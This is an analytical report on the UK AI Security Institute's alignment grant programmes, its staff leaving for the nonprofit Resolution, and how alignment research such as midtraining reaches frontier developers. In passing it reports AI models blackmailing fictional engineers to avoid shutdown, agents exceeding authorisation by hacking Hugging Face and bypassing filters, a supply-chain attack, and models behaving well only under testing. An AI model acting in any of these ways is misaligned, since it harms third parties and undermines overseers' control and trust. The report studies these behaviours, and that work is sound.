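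Charter models that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as those that hadn't, so a developer who checked a model's values by asking about them would have missed the switch.

The handbook also gave models only limited help with rules that the training examples left out. The researchers trained models on five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. Midtraining raised the largest model's success on those two from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the researchers removed documents that showed a model following the two rules and kept only descriptions of the rules.

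The effect of midtraining also depended on the method of later training. In another model, midtraining raised Charter-following by 34% when the later training used worked examples, but by only 8% when it used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Some models quoted the Charter in their reasoning but still picked the profitable ship.

These results are strong, but they come from one artificial game. The researchers used a shortened version of assistant training, with about a tenth of the data that went into the open model they took as a guide. They acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies, which keep theirs mostly secret. Midtraining may work better on frontier models than it did here, since it had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model and the largest model gained the most on the missing rules. But the companies have published little evidence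 on this.

This study probably took shape after the fund chose its winners, because it builds on midtraining experiments published in 2026 and full proposals were due in October 2025. It is therefore better evidence that the fund led to additional research than a paper that was nearly finished when the money arrived, although Coefficient Giving might have paid for all of it. Any developer that uses midtraining could apply the main lesson with little effort by searching its later training data for small numbers of examples that contradict the intended principles.

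### Which projects need a frontier developer

Several projects can produce results without a developer's help. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is writing a general mathematical account of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. He is also studying, with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari, what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Zhijing Jin, in Toronto, is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when many AI agents work together.

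Yonatan Kahn's project, also in Toronto, is even further from the companies. He plans to train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. The researchers set the parameters of the simulation, so they can check whether a model has discovered them or only learned surface patterns. They couldn't check this with text from the web, because nobody knows the true process that produced it.

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes all of 3,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail up to 100,000 times daily. Amii (2026), the Alberta AI institute where Jiang is a fellow, says she will adapt tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

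One such method is to test the dangerous cases on purpose and then correct for how rare they are. If one question in 100,000 is of a risky type and the model fails on 2% of those, its overall failure rate is one in five million. Estimating that rate would take a few thousand risky questions, compared with many millions of random ones. Outsiders could run the test through a company's ordinary paid service, but they would need the company's help to learn how often users ask the risky questions.

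Linglong Kong, also in Alberta, wants to know whether a small amount of corrective training can fix a model that has started to misbehave after release, or whether stronger safeguards are needed. In the shipping game, a few examples changed what the models did, which gives some hope that a small correction could work. But the models' answers about their own values hardly changed, so a model could seem fully corrected in conversation when it wasn't. Kong can begin with open-weight models, but only a developer could find out whether the same amount of correction works on its own system.

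Developers' cooperation probably matters most for the German project on test awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Tests would be worthless if a model behaved well only while taking them. The ELLIS Institute team plans to train "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw for researchers to study, and to build tools that detect and reduce test awareness. It will release the models and tools as open source.

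Some of these tools read a model's internal activity. The researchers can run them on open-weight models, but customers of a closed model see only its answers. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to run the tools on its own closed models, or give AISI or the researchers enough access.

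## Departures from the alignment team and the fate of the second round

Several of the people who ran the competition left AISI within months of the awards, and the institute dropped its plan to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Some of the first 60 grants run for two years, so AISI will probably still be overseeing them in 2028.

### The round planned for summer 2026

When ministers announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said a second round was "due to open this summer". In March, UK AISI was still telling prospective applicants to expect it then.

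In May, Geoffrey Irving announced that he was leaving AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* he called it his favourite job to date, but wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there. He would stay on as an adviser. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, that it was better for his partner to be in the United States, and that he could do his work only in the Bay Area or London. The interviewer, Tom Reed, a former AISI colleague, did not press him, but there seems to be no public evidence of another motive.

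The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and later renamed itself Resolution. In July it announced a grant of $160 million. By 13 August the UK AI Security Institute had changed the notice on the Alignment Project's website. The institute was now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason for the change on the website and does not appear to have given one elsewhere. The departures fall between the two notices, but neither Irving's farewell nor Resolution's announcements mention the second round, and other events between March and August could also explain the change.

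A lack of money is one possible explanation. While the first round was under way, Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. The backers who joined in February brought about £12 million, slightly less than the shortfall, and AISI says it has awarded all of it. A second round would have needed new money, and ministers promised the round without specifying a budget.

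The government was also reorganising AISI, and on 22 July it announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, was the new director. Adam Beaumont, whom UKTN described as interim director, was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reported a further change. An institute that loses its chief scientist, director and parent department in one summer might well postpone an international competition.

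AISI may also want a different kind of scheme. In August it wrote that the coalition might consider larger projects in future. The phrase "academic grant programs" could also mean less room for nonprofits such as LawZero and Arcadia Impact, though AISI may not have meant it strictly. The notice refers researchers to AISI's general grants page, which still advertised the Challenge Fund at the end of May.

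### What a grant fund loses with its scientists

Resolution listed seven founders, of whom Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a model settles on as it learns. More of AISI's alignment researchers joined them, but neither AISI nor Resolution has published how many moved or stayed. In a job advert from the summer of 2025, AISI described its alignment team as new and named Irving as the team's research lead.

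AISI has over 100 technical staff, so it can lose a few people in most areas, but alignment is harder to cover. The alignment team wrote the Alignment Project's agenda, and Irving and his colleagues reviewed the 800 applications themselves. Many of the funded projects are in mathematics or economics, so an expert on biological weapons or hacking cannot easily take over.

Lack of expertise is a bigger obstacle to a second round than lack of staff time. Suppose the round also drew 800 short applications and 100 full proposals. If staff spent ten minutes on each application and five hours advising on each full proposal, they would need a little over 630 hours, or about four people for a month. If each of the 60 existing projects takes three hours a month, that adds 180 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. A small team could do all this if its members had the expertise to judge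 the proposals.

Judging progress takes the same skill. Suppose a grantee promises a theorem about debate by June and delivers one. An administrator can confirm that the paper arrived, but it takes a specialist to notice that the theorem assumes the two debaters always know which of their arguments are flawed, which removes the main difficulty. A team might also miss its milestone because it found good reason to think the theorem is false, and an administrator might cut its funding for that.

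Without specialists, officials can still use their powers to raise, cut or redirect grants, but they would be guessing.

It is unclear who advises the 60 teams now. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported in February that the package included continuing mentorship from AISI's leading scientists. In August, AISI was still offering grantees an expert "to bounce ideas off throughout the project", but it does not seem to have named any new sponsors. The remaining members of the alignment team could do some of the advising, and Irving could help as an adviser. Brooks explained that the four Canadian teams also belong to a research programme in Canada. A few grantees may keep talking to the people who left. The study of alignment midtraining, which the Alignment Project helped fund, had a co-author at Resolution.

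Now that the government has divided DSIT's work among other departments, somebody must take over the monthly reports and payments. Governments often transfer contracts, so this is unlikely to stop any research, though even a short delay would affect a small nonprofit that is paid in arrears.

The projects can probably survive with less advice. Public funders often choose professors carefully and then leave them alone, and good researchers can work well without a monthly call. Newcomers to alignment would miss the help most. An economist who knows mechanism design but has never trained a model, for example, benefits from a colleague who can say which assumptions are realistic.

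### Seven months and six weeks

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million and got $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Resolution wrote that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. AISI took almost seven months from launching the Alignment Project to announcing its awards. The table converts dollars at the rate implied by OpenAI's donation (£5.6 million for $7.5 million).

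| | Alignment Project, first round | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Public launch, 30 July 2025 | First conversation |
| End | Awards announced, 20 February 2026 | Grant confirmed |
| Time taken | 29 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Proposals considered | Over 800 | 1 |
| Recipients | 60 | 1 |
| Sum | About £27 million | $160 million (about £120 million) |
| Firm commitment | Subject to monthly reviews | $108 million (about £80 million) |

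Coefficient Giving committed over four times as much money in about a fifth of the time. The comparison is partly unfair, because AISI had to publish rules, wait six weeks for applications and compare hundreds of unfamiliar applicants, while Coefficient Giving had to judge one group led by a well-known scientist. It could also award the money without a competition. A government that gave £80 million to a former official's new organisation after six weeks would have to justify the decision.

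AISI announced the awards three months later than planned. The delay may have been worthwhile if AISI was waiting for extra money, because the fund nearly doubled.

Coefficient Giving also limited its risk by making the remaining $52 million, about a third of the total, depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. AISI could do the same and still hold open competitions. It could pay a promising team for six months and promise more if the first results were good, which is roughly what it planned for the Systemic Safety Grants, whose second phase did not appear.

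### What Resolution will do with the money

Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mainly in Berkeley, with some working remotely from places such as London and Melbourne. A few research directors will each run a group and report to Irving. The groups' subjects overlap heavily with the Alignment Project's agenda and include learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Irving thinks developers do far too little theory of this kind.

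Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". It will spend heavily on AI systems that do research. Theory suits this approach because a computer can check formal proofs, so an AI system can try a thousand proofs of a conjecture and discard the ones that fail. Somebody would still have to interpret the results of a thousand mediocre experiments.

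The founders acknowledge that a correct proof can still be useless if it starts from the wrong definition of honesty or safety. They expect people to choose most of the definitions for now, and are not confident that automation will work in time.

Resolution is a poor replacement for the second round. It wants experienced researchers and has no plans to train people at the start of their careers, and it worries that it may reduce their opportunities. It may also compete with smaller groups for the few people who could lead a team. A psychologist or economist who wants to stay at a university and spend a year on alignment could have applied to AISI but has little reason to apply for a job at Resolution.

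Resolution plans to regrant a small part of the $108 million, passing it on to others much as the Alignment Project does. This budget is for good alignment research outside Resolution and for software and other resources that the field shares. Resolution has not published the sum. If it were 5%, it would be about £4 million, enough for about nine projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. Resolution has not promised an open call either, so the money could go mostly to people its staff already know.

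Those staff know a lot of people, and reading all those proposals gave them an unusually good picture of who wants to work on alignment. It would be improper for them to use the confidential contents, but they will remember which teams impressed them. The 41 shortlisted teams that AISI did not fund are obvious candidates for Resolution's grants.

### Whether Britain lost out

On a pessimistic reading, the UK government has lost its ability to steer alignment research. It spent two years building a team that could write a research agenda and judge the responses, and then the team's leaders left for an organisation funded by an American philanthropy. Replacing them will be hard. Irving said AISI found it much easier to recruit talented junior people than senior researchers, and Resolution says it will pay well above nonprofit and university salaries, which few government departments could match.

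On the other reading, AISI served as an incubator for an independent organisation with over four times the Alignment Project's money. Some evidence supports this. Resolution's founders wrote that the work AISI's alignment team and Timaeus had done together was one of the main reasons for joining forces. When Irving left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a developer. He changed his mind while in government, and later called his earlier view "a bad take" because there was far more for independent researchers to do than he had realised.

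AISI deserves only part of the credit. Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind long before he joined the government, and he helped develop the standard method of training models on human ratings. Daniel Murfet had already given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. A donor might have backed the two of them without AISI. The institute's contribution was probably to introduce them and perhaps to speed up their work by a year or two.

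Leaving government may also make it easier to deliver bad news. The founders wrote that they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment. Irving later corrected this, saying they should publish obstacles all the time and not save them for an emergency. In *Import AI 461*, his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Clark welcomed the independence that would let such an organisation raise the alarm about developers, which could include his own company. The independence has limits, because Resolution hopes for access to developers' best models and expects much of the new philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

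The move was probably good for alignment research as a whole, but it looks worse for the British government. Irving explained in the interview that other governments took research by nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI systems, more seriously when AISI presented it alongside its own. Resolution now needs that sort of help. If Resolution proves that a popular way of training models fails at high levels of capability, a minister will want somebody in government who can read the proof and say whether it matters, and the people best qualified to do that have just left.

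AISI still works on alignment. On 23 October 2026, its *Blog* published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). But AISI could do good work on how existing models misbehave without anyone who can assess a theorem about future ones. In his farewell, Irving asked experienced researchers to take over his old job. If someone of that calibre accepts, a new academic programme could be good. Otherwise, AISI might do better to let the research councils run it.

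## Whether grant-funded research reaches frontier developers

Developers can take up outside research to different degrees. They may cite or test it, which shows that somebody there read it. They may adopt a method from it to train or monitor their models. Or they may change a decision, such as when to train or release a model. A citation takes a line of text, a new training stage takes engineers' time and computing power, and a postponed release can cost months of sales.

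AISI announced the Alignment Project's awards only in February 2026, and the papers on mechanism design and midtraining came out that September. Even excellent work could hardly have changed how a company trains its models by the end of the year. The most informative case so far is an older, smaller grant to two researchers in Cambridge.

### Published methods

The most obvious way for grant-funded research to reach a frontier developer is through a paper with enough detail for the company's staff to try the method. This fails if nobody at the company reads the paper, the result does not hold on larger models, or the company has already solved the problem privately.

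Cameron Tice and Puria Radmard founded the nonprofit Geodesic Research in July 2025. They had previously received $124,660 (about £93,000) from AISI for a project, and $210,000 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Geodesic did not say which AISI scheme the money came from. Tice and Radmard may be among the Challenge Fund's unnamed winners, because the sum fits that fund's range and the Alignment Project had not yet launched.

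Their best-known work concerns what models learn from stories about AI. The internet is full of text in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on enough of it might come to expect AIs, including itself, to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They added synthetic documents to the training data in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, often considers the bad option, and picks the good one.

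All the models then went through the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless and asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the ordinary model picked the bad one 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. The documents lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points. They worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the initial training, which makes the method easier to adopt because a company can apply it to a model it already has.

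OpenAI's researchers took up the idea within about three months. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a control skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have made the comparison less clear.

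On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the three versions ranked as Tice and colleagues would have predicted, though with smaller gaps. On most of the chat tests, the good and bad documents had about the same effect, and both versions did at least as well as the control. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it can pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI's researchers suggested that reading about AI misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in the documents misbehaves, may help a model learn good conduct later, but they had no firm explanation.

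OpenAI cited the work and used computing power to test it, but has given no sign of adopting it. Its researchers said they were still interested in other versions of the idea. The negative result may have been useful to the company if it was considering adding such a stage to its training.

Personal contact probably helped. Tomek Korbak, lead author on OpenAI's test, had also led a 2023 study on shaping a model's behaviour through its initial training data. Tice and colleagues thanked him for comments on their paper, and he now advises Geodesic. OpenAI's researchers thanked Kyle O'Brien, who leads Geodesic's work on the method. Most grantees in economics or pure mathematics have no such contact at a developer.

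It is also unclear how much AISI's money contributed to this work. Tice and colleagues thanked a supercomputing centre in Bristol, among others, for computing power, but did not mention an AISI grant. AISI later gave Geodesic computing worth about $500,000 for the first three months of 2026, but Tice and colleagues had posted their results on a forum by 22 December 2025. The earlier cash may have paid for something else, since Radmard's first work at Geodesic was on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary text. AISI did contribute expertise through David Africa, a co-author of the paper whom Geodesic names as its research sponsor at AISI.

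### Did Anthropic adopt the method?

Geodesic claims more than a citation, writing that frontier labs "are now using these techniques in production" and giving Anthropic as its example. If this use resulted from the grant, it would be the clearest success of any AISI scheme.

Anthropic does use something very similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers concluded that the safety training had left gaps, where the model fell back on what its initial training had taught it to expect of AIs. So they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

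However, the dates do not fit Geodesic's claim. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, whose system card came out in November 2025, a month before Tice and colleagues made their results public. Kutasov and colleagues also compared their method to Anthropic's own earlier work. Someone at Anthropic might have heard about Geodesic's results early, but there is no public evidence of this.

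The idea is also older than both papers. *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post that celebrated Anthropic's change, traced it to Korbak's 2023 study. The post's author had been recommending the approach for years. Other papers on it appeared in 2025, before Tice and colleagues'. Readers objected that Anthropic had added its documents after the initial training, and the author agreed that "midtrained" might be the better word.

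Baines and colleagues' shipping-game study, which the Alignment Project helped fund, tests the same family of methods. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Published | Models | Training after the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | December 2025 | 6.9 billion parameters | Assistant training without reinforcement learning | Bad choices fell from 34% to 9% |
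| OpenAI | March 2026 | About the size of o4-mini | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning | Good documents did little better than bad ones outside the original kind of question |
| Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | Anthropic's small and medium models | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness | The gains survived and grew |
| Baines and colleagues | September 2026 | Up to 110 billion parameters | Worked examples or reinforcement learning in an invented game | The gains shrank sharply with a few contrary examples, and with reinforcement learning |

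The apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic may come from their use of different kinds of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encourage. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, which have little to do with ethics, and this may have overwhelmed the documents' effect. Developers need both kinds of training, so they would want to know which effect is stronger when they combine them.

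Baines and colleagues varied how much more the rule-following ship cost than the cheapest one. As the price difference rose, models that had seen no contrary examples kept choosing the rule-following ship, while models that had seen a few chose it less and less. A company that tested its model only with small temptations might therefore miss a failure that larger temptations would expose.

That would be useful to any developer that trains this way, but the recorded influence so far is of companies on grantees. Baines and colleagues cited Anthropic's research as an example of the approach they were testing. In May, Anthropic published its own variant, which teaches a model the reasons behind its rules. Baines and colleagues could not check their version against the companies' versions, and they asked for more openness.

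These dates suggest roughly how long research takes to reach developers. OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' documents within about three months. More than two years passed between Korbak's 2023 study and the first Claude model that Anthropic trained in a similar way, and the study may not have led to that training. The Alignment Project's 2026 papers could already have been cited, but at that pace adoption would not show until about 2028.

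### Computing power, models and data

Some grants include computing power and credits, which are meant to let university teams run experiments large enough for developers to take seriously.

Geodesic has benefited most visibly. The computing AISI provided was worth about four times the earlier cash grant, though Geodesic said at the time that it was short of staff, not computing. It now experiments on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. OpenAI used a model of about that size for its published test, so outsiders can work at the scale of some published company research, though they remain far from the scale of the companies' newest models.

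Credits do not close that gap, because a grantee cannot use them to retrain a closed model from an early stage, as Anthropic did. Access may also get worse. Resolution expects that some of the best models will stay off the open market for long periods, and that developers may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security. In some cases, the developer may not be the only one who decides whether to share a model.

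Sharing has worked better in the other direction. Tice and colleagues released their models and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, and OpenAI used part of that text in its test. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff would have had to write the documents themselves, and they might not have done so. The Systemic Safety Grants required open-source software, and this example suggests that AISI could cheaply improve its grants by also asking every suitable project to release its data and test questions in a form that a company's engineers can use in an afternoon.

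### Hiring and personal contacts

A developer could also gain the research by hiring a grantee. But many of the known grantees are established professors who are unlikely to leave their universities, so this route depends mainly on their students and junior colleagues. New employees also have to work on the company's priorities, which may not include the grant's subject.

Some of the best-documented career moves around AISI's alignment work have been away from frontier developers. Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI and then for a nonprofit. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Reed (2026), Irving argued that many safety researchers at companies should leave for governments or nonprofits, because companies already have so many that one more adds less. Geodesic's founders considered jobs at frontier labs and decided against them, partly because they wanted to publish everything.

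Grant-funded researchers can have contacts at frontier developers without taking jobs there. Geodesic's advisers work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They tell Geodesic which risks worry them and their colleagues, and what kind of experiment would persuade a company to study a method in-house. The labs advised that it is easier for a company to add a stage to an existing model than to change its initial training. Geodesic has since moved away from training models from scratch.

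This probably makes Geodesic's work more likely to be useful to a developer. It also means that the companies influenced the nonprofit before it influenced them. If every grantee took such advice, outside research would become more like the companies' own, and there would be less reason to fund it separately.

The Alignment Project's links with companies are looser. OpenAI did not promise to use any of the results when it announced its donation. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, told Computer Weekly that the support "complements our internal alignment work", which does not imply that OpenAI will use the funded research in that work. Zico Kolter, who advises the fund, sits on OpenAI's board, but boards do not choose training methods. Sydney Levine's link to Google DeepMind may be weaker than the government's announcement implied, because UK AISI lists her as a visiting researcher.

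The strongest link between the grant-funded research and a frontier developer is probably Andrew Koh, who works partly at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the mechanism design paper with the grantees. He can explain its results to colleagues who haven't come across the paper. Google DeepMind gave the fund no money, which suggests that a shared research interest helps findings reach a developer more than a donation does.

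### AISI's own tests and advice

Grantees' methods could also reach developers through AISI's own tests of unreleased models. AISI's in-house alignment research shows where such a method might fit.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models given the role of research assistant inside a frontier lab would sabotage safety research. When asked to tell samples of test sessions from samples of real use, the models did little better than chance. The researchers warned that a model might still behave well in tests and misbehave only where it was confident of not being caught. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness deals with the same problem, so its tools would be an obvious addition to AISI's tests.

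If AISI used a grantee's tool, it could easily name the tool in its report, and it should be able to list any cases so far.

Without such a list, it is easy to credit the grants with things AISI's employees did. Irving told Reed that AISI had already strengthened the labs' protections against misuse and loss of control. He attributed this to AISI's independence and its own research, and did not mention the grants. As AISI's former chief scientist he is not a neutral judge of it, but he had no reason to play down a programme his own team ran.

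Another example is AISI's investigation of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the institute's own cyber tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, describe it in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. The practical changes they mention are to AISI's own security, isolation and monitoring of tests. Anything Anthropic learned from the episode did not come from grant-funded research.

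It is sometimes hard to separate grantees' work from that of AISI's staff. Tice and colleagues thanked Robert Kirk, who co-wrote both AISI reports, and David Africa co-wrote their paper as an outside group's sponsor. A reasonable rule is to credit a grant with what its grantees produced, and to count help from AISI staff as part of the grant only where AISI had assigned them to the project.

### Whether independent research adds options

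Irving concedes that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the best models. But in *Reflections on AISI* he argues that people who work at these companies come to see that research as the important kind, and that shared culture and some groupthink narrow the range further. His case for funding outsiders is that they can try other strategies, and that nobody knows whether the companies' own will be enough.

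Irving told Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan some mixture of training a model to have a good character, getting AI systems to help supervise each other, and monitoring them closely. He thinks the mixture could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are less capable than people in important ways, and he expects a sharp change once models become more capable than their supervisors.

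His own experience makes him doubt that good behaviour carries over to new tasks. At DeepMind around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a model trained to be fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. They could correct that with more training, but a similar surprise in a far more capable system might be impossible to correct.

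Irving also acknowledged that the companies have chosen quite different techniques for safeguards and character training, which weakens his argument somewhat. The companies have similar plans, but they are not all running the same experiments. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind teams for areas including supervision, interpretability and automated alignment research, and OpenAI papers on subjects from hidden scheming to resistance to attacks. But most of this work is experimental, which fits his complaint that theory gets too little attention.

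Extra options help only if a company can use them. Resolution's founders, including Irving, acknowledged that several nonprofits work on alignment theory but that none has yet affected how developers train models at frontier scale. They blamed the cost of engineering at that scale and good ideas being scattered among small groups, and they called the challenges of influencing frontier training within two or three years "immense".

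The two arguments are not independent, because Irving made the first while preparing to start Resolution, and the post containing the second lists him as first author. Together they make a good pitch for donors to fund a large nonprofit, on the grounds that the companies neglect theory and small nonprofits have not made it influential. Resolution was then raising its first money and preparing to seek at least ten times more if the early work went well.

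The admission still deserves some weight because it also reflects badly on the founders, several of whom worked at Timaeus, one of those nonprofits. Irving's work on training with human ratings did change frontier models, but he did it at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Nonprofits that run experiments have had more success reaching developers. Redwood Research is known for its work on control, and Irving recalled that no developer had control protections in place when AISI began to study them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed control monitors that check what their AI agents do. Neither Redwood nor AISI can claim sole credit, since the companies had their own reasons to watch their agents. The influence of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is clearer, because OpenAI used Apollo's evaluations in its own study of midtraining.

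On this evidence, the Alignment Project's experimental projects have the best chance of uptake in the next few years, especially those that produce a test or a dataset. The theoretical projects are closer to insurance, which is how OpenAI justified its donation. If the companies' methods keep working, nobody may ever need the theorems, and the absence of citations would not show that the money was wasted. A fairer test is whether each project produced an alternative that a company could use. Resolution also hopes to find out which approaches fail, and a company might find such a result easier to use than a new method, because it would only have to stop using the failed approach.

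### What stopped training in 2026

In the same year, developers did change important decisions about training and release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. METR published an independent investigation of the attack eight days after OpenAI announced the pause.

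OpenAI paused training more widely in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

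All of this evidence concerned OpenAI's own systems, so nobody could dismiss it as the product of a small model in an artificial game. In the Hugging Face case, another company had been attacked. A grantee with a theorem or an experiment on an open model can rarely offer evidence this hard to ignore. The people who saw the OpenAI evidence also worked for the company that could act on it.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging for the grants, because a test seems to have changed the release. Companies do use outsiders' tests, as OpenAI did with Apollo's. If a company routinely used a grantee's test for rare failures or test awareness, it could help stop a release years later, even if nobody remembered who had funded the test.

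Pauses could also create demand for methods that are normally too slow to use. Irving suggested to Reed that a developer might accept a training algorithm two to ten times slower during a temporary pause. Someone would need to have invented that algorithm by then. This fits the reason he gave for joining AISI, that risky actions are easier to avoid when there are plenty of safe ones.

None of this gives a grantee any power over a developer, because a grant agreement binds only the government and the university. If a grantee finds that a common way of training models teaches them to hide their aims, the grantee can publish the result, write to the companies and tell AISI. But the grantee has no right to inspect a company's training records to see whether its models have the fault, delay a release while somebody checks, or penalise a company that does nothing.

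AISI has no legal powers over developers, so it cannot do these things on the grantee's behalf either. The agreement penalises only the grantee, who can lose the money. OpenAI helped to pay but promised nothing about the results.

Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could substantially slow AI development if they agreed to. In his experience, the company heads do not want to act alone. A grantee might convince all of them that a method is dangerous, but could not assure them that the others would give it up too. That would take a law, a treaty or an agreement among the companies.

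## What the grants change in universities and nonprofits

Even if developers ignore the results, AISI's grants may still bring more people from more fields into AI safety, as most of the funders asked. Their success depends on what other funding researchers could already get and how much a grant of this size can change what someone studies.

### How AISI's money compares

AISI's Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with £15 million, more than Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, put that spending at about $12 million (£9 million). Transformer also compared the new fund with ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical methods for checking that AI systems are safe, which was about four times as large.

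The comparison with philanthropy was soon out of date. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, which committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, almost ten times the Alignment Project's total funding.

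These totals cover more than alignment. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, 14 times Transformer's count, because it includes security and training programmes. The foundation's Technical AI Safety team is probably a closer match for the Alignment Project. It made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS page for people who want to train as grantmakers at the foundation.

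The table converts dollars at about $1.34 to the pound.

| Funder and programme | Period | Sum | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Systemic Safety Grants | 2024–25 | £4 million | Budget for the first phase |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5 million | Budget; awards unpublished |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15 million | Announced at launch |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | About £27 million | Announced with the awards; may include computing credits |
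| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | £59 million | Budget for a programme of several years |
| Open Philanthropy, technical alignment and oversight only | 2024 | About £9 million | Transformer's estimate |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 2024 | £125 million | Funder's own total |
| Coefficient Giving, same categories | 2025 | £262 million | Funder's own total |
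| Coefficient Giving, same categories | 2026 | Over £740 million | Funder's projection |
| Coefficient Giving, Technical AI Safety team only | 2025 | Over £110 million | Rounded total |
| Frontier developers' own safety research | 2025–26 | – | No published figure found |

Developers do not appear to publish what they spend on safety research, and the amount would be hard to define because work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. A hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers, each costing £500,000 a year in pay and computing, would spend £50 million a year on them, nearly twice the Alignment Project's whole budget.

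Coefficient Giving also donates far more than the other philanthropies. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list compiled in 2026, puts its 2025 giving at $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the roughly $550 million from all the funders listed. Many of these figures are guesses, and some of the money is counted twice. Still, a nonprofit that disagrees with Coefficient Giving has few other places to seek funding, so even a small public scheme has some value as a second opinion.

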